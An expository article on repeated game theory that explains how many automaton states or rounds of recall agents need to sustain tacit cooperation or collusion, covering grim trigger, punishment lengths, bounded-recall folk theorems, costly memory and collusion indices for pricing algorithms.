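# How Much Memory Agents Need to Coordinate Tacitly

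## What tacit coordination is and why it needs memory

In tacit coordination, agents adjust their behaviour to one another for their joint benefit without communicating. Economists know it best from markets. Two petrol stations on the same road could undercut each other until neither earns much, but instead both keep their prices high for years, though the owners have never spoken. Competition authorities call this tacit collusion. The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, uses the term for competitors who coordinate "by recognising their mutual interdependence". Explicit collusion rests on an agreement, and antitrust policy typically targets agreements, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) note in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*.

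The high prices last only if undercutting is unprofitable. A station that cuts its price today takes customers from the other, but the rival may notice and cut its price too, so that many days of thin margins follow one day of extra sales. This prospect deters the owner from undercutting, and it depends on memory. An owner who set each day's price without knowing what happened on any earlier day could not respond to a cut, so the rival would do best to undercut every day. How much must each seller remember for the high prices to last?

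Sellers may charge high prices without coordinating, because they have not discovered that a lower price would earn them more. Calvano and colleagues therefore reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. Only these prices depend on memory in the way just described.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game with this structure. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below, with the row player's first, come from *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986).

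| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

For the petrol stations, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means cutting it. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. Defection is better either way, so two self-interested players get 0 each when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

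In a repeated game, the same two players play the same game many times, each sees what the other did, and each can base its next move on what happened before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in 1950. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, described a strategy now called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. He observed that two players who both use it are in equilibrium if the game has no fixed end.

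Whether cooperating is at least as good as defecting depends on how much future payoffs count. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 is worth 1.8 one round later and 1.62 two rounds later. δ can also be the probability that the game continues for another round, with almost no change to the mathematics. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates gets 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ... = 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets 3 in the first round and nothing after that. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

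Sellers of identical goods face a harder test. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, gives an example in which the cheapest seller takes the whole market. The sellers share the monopoly profit equally until one of them undercuts the others, and then all of them price at cost forever. A seller who undercuts slightly captures the entire monopoly profit for one round. A seller who keeps to the monopoly price gets 1/n of that profit in every round, where n is the number of sellers. The arrangement holds if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is one half for two sellers and nine tenths for ten.

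Much of the theory that follows assumes that players are perfectly patient, meaning that they don't discount future payoffs and care only about their long-run average payoff per round.

A player's punishment level, also called its minmax, limits how severely the other players can punish it. It is the lowest average payoff they can hold the player to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this level is 0, because a player can always secure 0 by defecting and the other can prevent it from getting more by defecting too. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. A player who chooses at random can guarantee an average of 0, but a player whose opponent can foresee its next move loses a point every round. What a player can secure therefore depends partly on what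 its opponents can predict.

The central result about repeated games is the folk theorem, which holds that patient players can sustain, in equilibrium, nearly any possible payoffs that give each player more than its punishment level. The name comes from the 1950s, when several theorists believed something like it before Robert Aumann proved a general version in 1959. The proof constructs an equilibrium in which players follow a prescribed pattern of moves and permanently punish anyone who departs from it. The pattern could be permanent cooperation, or a lopsided one in which both players cooperate in odd rounds but only the second cooperates in even rounds. The first then averages 2.5 and the second 0.5, which the second still prefers to the 0 it would get under punishment.

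The folk theorem does not predict which of the many possible equilibria real agents will reach. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and players who cannot talk must find another way to arrive at the same pattern. The economist Thomas Schelling found that people are often good at this. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, when he promised two people a prize if they named the same positive number, most chose 1. Memory matters more for keeping a pattern going than for finding it.

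The other gap is that the theorem puts no limit on how complicated a strategy may be. A strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for every possible history. According to Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the number of strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of a hundred rounds has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. No person or program could carry out most of these strategies.

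### Strategies as finite automata

A way to measure how complicated a strategy is came from Aumann's *Survey of repeated games* (1981). Both Rubinstein and Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, credit it with the proposal to model players in repeated games as finite automata. (Rubinstein adds that Jacob Marschak and C. B. McGuire had suggested automata for economics more generally, in notes they never published.)

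A finite automaton is a strategy written as a machine with a fixed number of internal states, one of which is the starting state. Each state specifies an action, and a set of rules determines the next state from the present state and the other player's last action. The number of states is the standard measure of the strategy's complexity.

A machine that always cooperates needs only one state. It cooperates in that state and stays there whatever the other player does. Its diagram is a single circle with an arrow looping back to itself.

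Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, needs two states, "cooperate" and "defect". The machine starts in "cooperate". After each round, it moves to or stays in the state that matches the other player's move in that round.

Grim trigger has the same two circles, the same start and the same arrow from left to right, but no arrow back. Once the machine reaches "defect", it stays there whatever the other player does. If an opponent defects only in round 3, tit for tat defects in round 4 and cooperates again in round 5, while grim trigger defects from round 4 onwards.

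Theorists count the states of the smallest automaton that can carry out a strategy, because the same strategy can also be written as a machine with superfluous states. Neyman gives an exact rule for finding that number. It equals the number of different plans the strategy prescribes for the rest of the game, counted across every history that could occur while the player follows the strategy. Grim trigger needs only two states, no matter how long the game has lasted, because after any history it prescribes either "cooperate until the other defects" or "defect for ever".

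Restricting players to automata also keeps the long-run average payoff well defined. Two machines have finitely many pairs of states, so a pair eventually recurs, and play then repeats in a cycle no longer than the product of their numbers of states. The payoff is the average over that cycle. The restriction by itself also leaves the folk theorem mostly intact. Rubinstein describes pairs of machines that follow a fixed pattern of moves and switch to permanent defection if the other departs from it. Against such a machine, no strategy of any complexity does better than following the pattern. However, the machines must be large enough to store the pattern, and the theorem does not give the required size.

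A second measure of memory is recall, the number of past rounds on which a strategy's moves can depend. Tit for tat has a recall of one round. A strategy can need few states but long recall, or many states but short recall. Ben-Porath gives the example of a player who answers a defection in the first round by defecting forever, but answers any later defection only until the opponent cooperates again. If an opponent cooperates after a thousand rounds of defection, whether the player should forgive depends on what happened in round 1, and no finite recall reaches back that far in a long enough game. Yet an automaton needs only four states: one for the opening round, one for ordinary cooperation, one for temporary punishment and one for permanent punishment. (Ben-Porath puts the number at three, but the opening round needs its own state because a defection there has a different consequence.)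 The automaton can play this strategy because it can keep one old fact and discard everything since, while a player with bounded recall remembers only the latest rounds, though in full.

Conversely, a short recall may involve many states. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) study two sellers who each choose among three prices and recall one round. That round has nine possible pairs of prices, and a seller can respond differently to each. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, which had fifteen prices, recalling one round gives 225 possible histories, and recalling two would give 50,625.

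These figures are capacities, and an agent's strategy may use far less. A seller who could tell nine situations apart but charges the low price in all of them is following a one-state strategy. An agent's memory capacity therefore sets only an upper limit on the complexity of its behaviour.

### Three uses of memory

An agent in a repeated game might put its memory to work in three ways, and it is easy to run them together.

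To cooperate with a partner, an agent has to detect a defection and respond to it. The number of memory states this requires depends on the game and on how patient the players are.

An agent might also use memory to exploit an opponent that has less of it. In matching pennies, a player who can predict the other's next move wins every round, but predicting a machine's moves requires some record of how the machine works and what state it is in. The memory a player needs therefore depends on how much its opponent has. Ben-Porath asks how complex a player's strategies must be before it gains anything from an opponent's being limited to strategies below a certain complexity.

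Finally, two agents might coordinate without a third noticing. For example, two bidders might take turns winning auctions on a long, irregular schedule. An auctioneer with records of only the last few sales may see only chance. A concealed correlation is a link between the actions of two or more players that another player has too little memory to detect. Whether the bidders can sustain it depends on the auctioneer's memory as well as their own.

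Each of these kinds of coordination has its own memory threshold, the amount of memory at which it becomes possible, or stops being possible, in a given game. The threshold for one kind can't be used for another, because an agent with ample memory to cooperate with a copy of itself may have far too little to exploit another agent.

### Measuring coordination between learning agents

In the prisoner's dilemma one can count how often the players cooperate. Markets have many possible prices, and researchers need a scale. The usual one is the collusion index, which Calvano and colleagues call the average profit gain:

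Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

All three profits are per firm. The index is 0 when the sellers earn what they would in the equilibrium of a single round, and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist who owned both firms. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives prices for a standard simulated market in which a unit costs $1 to make. The competitive price is $1.473 and the monopoly price is $1.925. Under the demand formula that Calvano and colleagues use, each firm earns about 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. If both firms charge the price halfway between, each earns about 0.304, and the index is 0.081 divided by 0.114, or roughly 0.7. Eschenbaum and Meylahn explain that the index is above 0.5 because it measures profits, which climb steeply at first and then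 flatten out as the price rises towards the monopoly level. An index of 0.7 can therefore occur when prices are only halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

The agents in such markets are often learning agents, which start without a strategy, try actions, observe what each one earns and shift towards the more profitable ones. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that Q-learning is the most common algorithm in research on collusion. It keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. A state is what the agent remembers of recent play, such as the last pair of prices.

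Once learning has ended, a strategy is a table with one action for each state, and the latest moves determine which row applies next. Researchers can therefore analyze it as a finite automaton. Calvano and colleagues treated a strategy as settled when the preferred action in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds. Eschenbaum and Meylahn draw such frozen strategies as graphs, with a node for each state and a single arrow from it to the next state.

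The equivalence holds only for a fixed strategy. An agent that is still learning must also remember its estimates from round to round. In the fifteen-price market, each seller has 3,375 estimates, one for every combination of state and price, and each can take a great many values. An automaton that reproduced the learning process would therefore be far larger than one that reproduced only the strategy it learns.

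## Counting the memory a cooperative strategy needs

Players who are patient enough need two states to sustain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger does it with two, and a one-state machine can't respond to a defection. Other outcomes take more states, and so do most punishments that eventually end. The counts below assume that using more states doesn't lower a player's payoff, although even a tiny reduction per state changes which strategies survive in equilibrium.

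### Choosing a measure

The number of states is the usual measure because there is a mechanical way to find it. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, state a version of Neyman's rule in which a machine playing the strategy needs one state for each distinct continuation, or plan for the rest of the game. If two histories lead to different continuations, the machine must be in different states after them, because its state is all it carries forward. So it can't have fewer states than continuations. It doesn't need more either, because one can build a machine with a single state for each continuation, in which every state prescribes the first move of its plan and the outcome of that round determines which plan applies next.

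One strategy is to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for three rounds and start again. A player using it has one plan while cooperating and a different one for each number of punishment rounds left (three, two or one). Any two of these four plans differ in at least one future move, so a machine that plays the strategy needs four states, which is also the number Rubinstein gives.

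Kalai and Stanford count continuations after every possible history, including those in which the player has broken its own plan. Neyman leaves those histories out. A strategy that always cooperates, but would defect forever after a single accidental defection, has two continuations by Kalai and Stanford's count and one by Neyman's. Kalai and Stanford's count is the relevant one for agents that make mistakes.

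A limit on recall implies a limit on the number of states a strategy needs, though the reverse is not true. With two players and two actions each, a round has four possible outcomes, so a player who recalls m rounds has at most 4^m histories to tell apart: 4 for one round, 16 for two, 64 for three and more than a million for ten. With n players and k actions each, the figure is k^(nm). A machine with one state per history can carry out any strategy with that recall, if it starts as though a fixed history had already been played. Most strategies need far fewer states. The three-round punishment requires a recall of three rounds, because the player must know how long ago the offence occurred, but it sorts the 64 histories into four groups and so needs only four states.

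The number of states in a strategy doesn't measure how hard it is to move between them. Rubinstein calls his own use of this measure "fairly naive" and suggests that a measure might also include the complexity of the transition rules. Grim trigger and tit for tat both have two states, but a player using grim trigger can stop watching the other player once punishment begins, while a player using tit for tat must watch every round. If watching is the main difficulty, tit for tat is the more complex strategy. In a later book chapter, *Complexity Considerations in Repeated Games*, Rubinstein considers it a merit that the results change with the measure, because the measure should reflect what the player finds difficult.

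Strategic entropy, which Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada introduced in *Strategic Entropy and Complexity in Repeated Games* (1999), measures how unpredictable a player is. The entropy of a random event, in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of its possible results, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A strategy's strategic entropy over n rounds is the entropy of play against the opponent that makes it largest. A player who tosses a fair coin in every round has a strategic entropy of n bits. Every deterministic strategy has zero, however many states its machine has, so the measure can't show how much memory cooperation takes. Falniowski (2020) also notes in *Entropy-Based Measure of Statistical Complexity of a Game Strategy* that strategic entropy does not measure complexity in the way that automaton size and recall do.

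A small memory limits how much randomness a player can produce. According to *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy* (Neyman and Okada, 2000), a player who picks at random among machines with m states has a strategic entropy of at most the order of m log m, because there are only so many such machines. In the prisoner's dilemma, there are 2^m × m^(2m) ways to fill in the moves and transitions, or about 10²³ for ten states. Choosing among them produces at most about 76 bits of entropy, however long the game lasts, and a player who tosses a fair coin each round exceeds that in round 77. This limit matters when players try to predict or deceive one another. For cooperation, the number of states is a more useful measure than entropy, with recall as a check on it.

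### How long to punish

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 at once (3 instead of 2), and each round of punishment then costs it 2 (0 instead of 2). If the punishment lasts k rounds and cooperation then resumes, defecting does not pay as long as

1 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + ... + δᵏ).

A player who defects each time cooperation resumes faces the same calculation every time, so this condition is enough. For one round of punishment, it requires δ ≥ 0.5. For two rounds, the lowest δ that satisfies it solves δ + δ² = 0.5, which gives (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366.

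| Punishment | States | Recall (rounds) | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two rounds | 3 | 2 | 0.366 |
| Three rounds | 4 | 3 | 0.343 |
| Permanent (grim trigger) | 2 | 1 | 0.333 |

Grim trigger, which punishes a defection forever, is the harshest punishment and works on the least patient players. It takes no more memory than the mildest punishment because it never has to count rounds, whereas a machine that stops punishing after three rounds needs extra states to count them. Grim trigger also needs to recall only the last round, if the player remembers its own move as well as the other's, because its own defection in that round shows that something went wrong earlier.

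The same calculation works for any prisoner's dilemma. Given the gain from defecting, the loss per round of punishment and the discount factor, one looks for the smallest k at which the discounted losses outweigh the gain. If defecting brought a gain of 5 and each punished round still brought a loss of 2, one or two rounds of punishment would not deter even the most patient player. A punishment that ends would have to last at least three rounds, which requires four states. Grim trigger would still need only two states, but the discount factor would have to be at least 5/7.

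Tit for tat is only an apparent counterexample, because a self-interested player would not carry out its threat to retaliate. It forgives, has two states and deters defection in this game at any discount factor δ of one third or more. It avoids counting by letting the offender determine how long the punishment lasts. To restore cooperation, the offender must cooperate for one round while the other player defects, at a payoff of −1. But when both players use tit for tat, one accidental defection leads them to take turns defecting. Each then earns 3 and −1 alternately, an average of 1 a round instead of 2. If δ is above one third, the injured player would do better to overlook the defection than to retaliate.

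Theorists rule out such threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the strategies must form an equilibrium after every history, including those that would never arise if everyone followed the strategies. The strategies in the table are subgame perfect if both the offender and the injured party defect throughout a punishment. Each machine must then also respond to its own player's slips, but this doesn't change the number of states.

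### Unequal splits

Permanent cooperation repeats one pair of moves. Most other payoffs require a cycle, and *Complexity Considerations in Repeated Games* gives a general construction for perfectly patient players. To sustain a repeating sequence of K outcomes, each machine has K states that follow the sequence and one more for permanent punishment, making K + 1. (A punishment of k rounds that leads back to the start of the cycle would take K + k.)

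The lopsided pattern in which only the second player cooperates in even rounds repeats every two rounds, so it takes three states. It also takes more patience than equal cooperation, with a discount factor of about 0.77 rather than one third. The second player is most tempted to defect in odd rounds, when it could take 3 immediately and get nothing afterwards.

Finer adjustments to the split need longer cycles. If the first player defects once every ten rounds, it averages 2.1 and the second player 1.7, and the construction uses eleven states. Defecting once every hundred rounds gives 2.01 and 1.97 and uses 101 states. The first player needs almost all of these states. Because the second player always cooperates, the first sees the same move every round and has to use its own states to count the rounds until it defects, which takes as many states as the cycle has rounds. Agents with small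 memories can therefore share equally or by some simple ratio, but they can't settle on a finely adjusted unequal split.

### Punishing with limited recall

Some strategies need only a few states but can't be sustained with finite recall. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, give an example in which two players take turns exploiting each other. The first defects in odd rounds and the second in even rounds, so each averages 1 in the game above. Enforcing this pattern with permanent punishment for any departure takes three states, but no finite recall makes it subgame perfect.

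Suppose the players recall M rounds, and only the oldest of these departs from the pattern. Both players should now defect forever. Suppose also that the pattern calls for the first player to cooperate next and the second to defect. If the first player cooperates, the second still defects as punishment, so the round fits the pattern and the one irregular round drops out of memory. The first player thus escapes permanent punishment by accepting a payoff of −1 for one round. Letting play resume after such histories does not fix the strategy, because the same opportunity then arises one round earlier. Repeating this change eventually removes the punishment altogether.

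Barlo and colleagues solve this by building a signal into the pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, each cycle opens with at least two rounds of mutual cooperation and then at least one of mutual defection, followed by whatever moves produce the desired payoffs. During a punishment both players defect, and neither can turn mutual defection into mutual cooperation alone, so neither can fake the signal. Players who remember the signal, and remember that play has followed the pattern since, know that the pattern is in force and can ignore everything before the signal.

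In a long cycle, the signal barely changes the average payoff, but players must remember more rounds. With two rounds of mutual cooperation, one of mutual defection and a hundred rounds of taking turns, each player averages about 1.01 instead of 1. The players must then recall about a hundred rounds to be sure of remembering the last signal.

With such signals, Barlo and colleagues prove a folk theorem for finite recall. For any margin of error, there is a recall length M that lets sufficiently patient players come within that margin of any feasible payoffs above their punishment levels, in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same M, which depends on the game and the margin, works for every target payoff and every sufficiently high discount factor. If there are more than two players, the game must also allow their payoffs to vary independently. The punishment levels here are those that players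 can enforce without randomizing. *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016) extends the result to the lower levels that randomized punishments can reach, provided that players can randomize in every round.

George Mailath and Wojciech Olszewski proved a related theorem in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, for more than two players and with strategies that can also depend on the date. Barlo and colleagues, whose own strategies do not depend on the date, point out that the date grows without limit, so a player who must know it does not really have a bounded memory.

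### More players, more prices and noise

With three or more players, the record must show who deviated, because punishing one player may take different moves from punishing another. Barlo and colleagues therefore give each player's punishment its own signal, and use another signal for the phase that follows, which rewards the players who carried out the punishment. The signals differ in how many times the players repeat a certain combination of moves. With n players, the longest punishment signal lasts n + 4 rounds and the longest reward signal 2n + 5. For three players, these are 7 and 11 rounds, and for ten, 14 and 25. The longest punishment itself grows to n + 5 times its basic length. These lengths are specific to this construction, and a cleverer one might need fewer rounds.

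A machine's future play depends only on its current state and on what happens next, so a player facing one needs to track only that state. A best reply therefore never needs more states than the machine has. Against several machines, the player may need a state for every combination of their states. Kalai and Stanford study subgame perfect equilibria that survive small changes in the discount factor. They show that in these equilibria, for almost all payoffs, a player's strategy has at most as many states as the product of its opponents' state counts. With two players, each count limits the other, so the two must be equal. With three, a player who faces two four-state opponents may use up to sixteen states.

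A finer price grid raises the number of histories but can shorten the recall that sellers need. Two sellers with fifteen prices can produce 225 outcomes in a round. With 100 prices they could produce 10,000, while adding a third seller to the fifteen-price market would give 3,375. But when prices are fine enough, a seller can charge slightly different amounts after different histories. The last price then records everything before it, so a pricing rule that depends only on the last round can respond indirectly to much earlier events. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, prove that the folk theorem holds with one round of recall when players have a rich enough choice of actions. Two-player games must also allow a single punishment that can serve for both players. The paper gives examples, outside its assumptions, of equilibrium payoffs that one round of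 recall cannot reach.

Noise makes forgiveness worth the extra states it needs. Suppose both players see the same record of each round, and one time in a hundred it shows a player's cooperation as a defection. With two players, such an error then occurs about once every fifty rounds. Under grim trigger, the first error ends cooperation for good. Players with a discount factor of 0.4 could instead use a two-round punishment, which needs a third state, and still cooperate in about 96 per cent of rounds.

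Noise can prevent players with finite recall from cooperating. Barlo and colleagues describe a result by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota on a prisoner's dilemma in which the players see only an imperfect public record of past moves. For some payoffs and error rates, permanent defection is the only equilibrium with finite recall in which both players always respond to the record in the same way as each other, no matter how patient they are. Unlimited recall allows other equilibria. Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski later proved a folk theorem with finite recall by letting the players respond differently from each other. Their result also requires a record detailed enough to identify who did what, and the length of recall depends on the discount factor. A memory threshold calculated for perfect observation may therefore be far too low for a noisy market.

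### Small neural networks

Theorists have also counted the parts of neural networks instead of the states of automata. Cho's *Bounded rationality, neural network and folk theorem in repeated games with discounting* (1994) proves a folk theorem for two players using networks with at most seven units. Each unit performs only an elementary calculation, such as taking a maximum or minimum or comparing a number with a threshold. Seven units are enough for every payoff that gives both players more than their punishment level. For the prisoner's dilemma, Cho's *Perceptrons Play the Repeated Prisoners-Dilemma* (1995) shows that one such unit is enough if mutual cooperation is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

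This does not conflict with the 101 states for a finely adjusted split, because units and states measure different things. Seven on-off switches have 128 joint settings, too few to track the position in a cycle of a thousand rounds. A fixed number of units can produce every payoff only if the numbers passing through them can take very many values, and the count of units does not measure that precision. A network with few units may therefore correspond to an automaton with very many states, so its size alone does not show that it cannot coordinate.

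### Small strategies that are hard to find

A strategy can have few states and still be difficult to work out. Rubinstein notes that his model leaves out the effort of computing optimal rules. Computer scientists usually treat a problem as easy if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, Gilboa (1988) asked how hard it is to find the best automaton to play against opponents whose automata are known. The problem is easy in this sense when the number of players is fixed and difficult when it is not. If each opponent has four states, the number of situations to plan for grows from four with one opponent to 4¹⁰, or more than a million, with ten.

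Uncertainty about a single opponent causes similar trouble. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, considered a player who knows only the probabilities with which the opponent uses various automata. Finding a best response is difficult, and so is checking whether a given automaton is one. Against twenty candidate machines of two states each, the player might have to track up to 2²⁰ combinations of states. Both problems become easy if the number of candidates is known in advance.

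Papadimitriou (1992), in *On players with a bounded number of states*, studied players whose own states are limited. This limit rules out the simplest method, mirroring the opponent's machine state for state. A four-state player facing a twenty-state machine has to treat some of the opponent's states alike, and there are about 45 billion ways to sort twenty states into four groups.

These results assume that the player knows the game. In *Uncoupled automata and pure Nash equilibria*, Babichenko (2010) studies players who each know only their own payoffs. He works out how many states their automata need to guarantee that play reaches an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, in every game that has one. An agent uses these states to find an equilibrium, and needs them on top of any it uses to sustain cooperation.

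## Working out what happens when memory is costly

Grim trigger sustains cooperation with two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing, but two players who both use it never enter the punishing state. If keeping a state has any cost, each player would rather drop that one. A player who has dropped it can no longer punish, so the other can defect freely. An arbitrarily small cost can therefore undo cooperation that two states would otherwise sustain. Whether it does depends on how players simplify their strategies, which theorists have modelled in several ways.

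### Dropping the unused state

In Rubinstein's model, two perfectly patient players each choose a machine to play the prisoner's dilemma forever. Each player prefers the machine with the higher average payoff, however many states it has, and chooses the one with fewer states if the averages are equal. Economists call this ordering lexicographic. It represents a deduction every round for each state in the machine, whether or not the machine enters that state. The deduction is too small to outweigh any difference in average payoff.

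Suppose both players use grim trigger. Each averages 2, and no machine does better against it. But a one-state machine that always cooperates also averages 2 and needs less memory, so each player prefers it. Once one player has switched, the other can defect in every round and average 3. Tit for tat fails in the same way, because two players who use it never enter its "defect" state. Players keep a threat only if the states that carry it out are also used in ordinary play. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities, which tend to decay when nobody uses them.

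He also requires the equilibrium to be semi-perfect, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium because neither player would want to replace its machine at the start or in any later round. A state that the machine will never enter again is then as wasteful as one it never enters at all.

Two results restrict what such pairs can do. Neither machine enters the same state twice in the cycle that play settles into. If the first player's machine did, the second player could repeat only the part of the cycle between the two visits, or only the rest. If one part gave the second player a higher payoff than the whole cycle, it would switch to that part. If both gave the same payoff, it could repeat one of them with fewer states.

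The other result is that both players change their actions in the same rounds. If the first player changes its action from one round to the next and the second does not, the second is using an extra state only to keep count. It can merge its two states and use the first player's change to tell when to move on. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cycle can therefore combine mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or combine the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, but it cannot include outcomes from both pairs.

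Permanent mutual cooperation fails this test because every state in the cycle would have to cooperate, leaving no state that could punish a defection. Adding some mutual defection to the cycle does not help. Suppose the machines alternate between one round of mutual cooperation and one of mutual defection, using two states each. A player that defects in the cooperative round gets 3 instead of 2. The other machine can only respond by defecting next, as it would have done anyway, or by cooperating again, which is even better for the offender. In a longer cycle, the machine could jump to a different point so that the offender misses a stretch that pays more than the cycle's average. Rubinstein shows that every cooperative round would need such a stretch after it. But these stretches could be joined to cover the cycle a whole number of times, so they cannot all pay more than its average.

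Besides permanent defection, only taking turns at exploitation passes the test. In the simplest case, one player defects while the other cooperates, and they switch roles every round. Each machine needs two states. A machine whose turn it is to exploit keeps defecting until the other cooperates, so the state that earns the payoff of 3 also enforces the arrangement. Each player averages 1, half of what mutual cooperation would give. If one player gets longer turns, the split is unequal, but the two averages always add up to 2, and both must be above 0.

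### Opening with a defection

If players choose their machines once and cannot revise them, two states are again enough for cooperation. Rubinstein gives a machine that starts in "defect", stays there if the other player cooperates, and moves to "cooperate" once the other player defects. It then stays in "cooperate" until the other player defects, which returns it to "defect". Two players who both use this machine defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards.

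Two copies of this machine defect together once and then cooperate forever. Checking that they are in equilibrium means comparing the replies available to a player who faces the machine.

| Reply | States | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same machine | 2 | 2 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | −1 |

A player who always defects alternates between payoffs of 0 and 3. A player who always cooperates never brings the machine out of "defect" and gets −1 every round. No larger machine averages more than 2, so neither player gains by changing machines. Players keep the punishment state because they need it to get through the first round.

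The pair fails Rubinstein's stricter test in round 2. Both machines are then in "cooperate" and will never need to defect again, so each player could switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates. The right test for a real agent depends on whether anyone can revise its strategy during the game. If the strategy is fixed, cooperation still requires at least two states, though the players don't cooperate in the first round.

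The equilibrium also holds when costs are not tiny. If each state costs c per round, the two-state machine earns 2 − 2c and permanent defection earns 1.5 − c, so cooperation holds as long as c is at most 0.5. With a negligible cost and some impatience, cooperation holds if the discount factor is above one half, compared with one third for grim trigger with free memory.

*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) works out which payoffs players can sustain when each chooses a machine once. In symmetric games where each player has two actions, every Nash equilibrium payoff lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, one diagonal runs from 0 each to 2 each, and the other joins the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other. Players can always attain the payoffs on the first diagonal.

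When memory is costly, only two line segments remain of the region of payoffs that the folk theorem allowed. The pattern in which the players average 2.5 and 0.5 lies on neither segment. The second player always cooperates in that pattern, so it needs only one state, but with one state it can't punish the first player for defecting every time.

Rubinstein and Abreu construct equilibria that begin with a long stretch of mutual punishment, in which each machine passes through every state it would need to punish the other. Any later deviation restarts this punishment. The players therefore have to carry out the punishment once to be able to threaten it later.

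### Choosing among machines at random

In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) change two of the assumptions behind this result. They subtract a real cost of c per machine state from each player's average payoff, and they let players choose their machines at random.

Making larger machines more costly changes nothing by itself, because without randomizing, a player already has a best reply no larger than the machine it faces. Random choice alone adds some payoffs, as Hernández and Solan show in a game with three actions, but they don't settle which ones it adds in general. With both changes, the folk theorem holds again for two players. As c approaches zero, they can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above the levels to which each can hold the other without randomizing.

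Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defects alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. The target is a six-round cycle with one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation and three in which only the first player cooperates. The players' average payoffs are 7/6 and 19/6, a point on neither diagonal. With free memory, a six-round cycle takes seven states.

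When memory is costly, the players first defect together for k³ rounds, where k sets the size of the machines. They then alternate between blocks of cooperation and blocks of defection for about 2k² rounds before starting the six-round cycle. During the cycle, the machines can reuse states from the long middle phase. This saves memory, but a machine in a reused state has to accept either move from the other player, so an opponent who knew which states were reused could defect there without punishment.

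Each player hides its machine's weak points by choosing at random among k/4 machines that reuse different states. An opponent could search for the weak points, but every wrong guess sets off k³ rounds of punishment, and the opponent's machine would need k³ extra states to get through them and try again. The cost of those states exceeds the tiny gain from finding a weak point, but if memory were free, the opponent would build an enormous machine to get it.

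Hernández and Solan's proof therefore requires the cost per state, c, to lie between 12/k⁴ and η/(4k³), where η is smaller than the amount by which either player's target exceeds its punishment level. In the example η must be below 1/6, so the lower limit is below the upper one only if k is above 288. The smallest k that fits the construction is 292, at which each machine has about 25 million states and each state may cost at most about 1.7 billionths of a point. The proof shows that such equilibria exist, and a construction with smaller machines may be possible, but the proof gives no reason to expect agents with small memories to reach these payoffs.

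Rubinstein and Abreu pointed out that choosing at random is a complex operation, which a player trying to limit complexity would avoid. Hernández and Solan reply that an agent's designer may have far more computing power than the agent, and that a player may not know which of several machines it will meet. Their theorem doesn't extend to three or more players, because it is unclear how, in normal play, a machine could use the states for punishing each separate opponent.

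### Foreseeing the consequences

In Rubinstein's model, a player who drops its punishment state ignores what the other player will do next. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, assumes that players are more cautious. In Chen's "lean equilibrium", neither player can raise its payoff by changing its machine, and neither can simplify its machine without giving one of them a reason to deviate.

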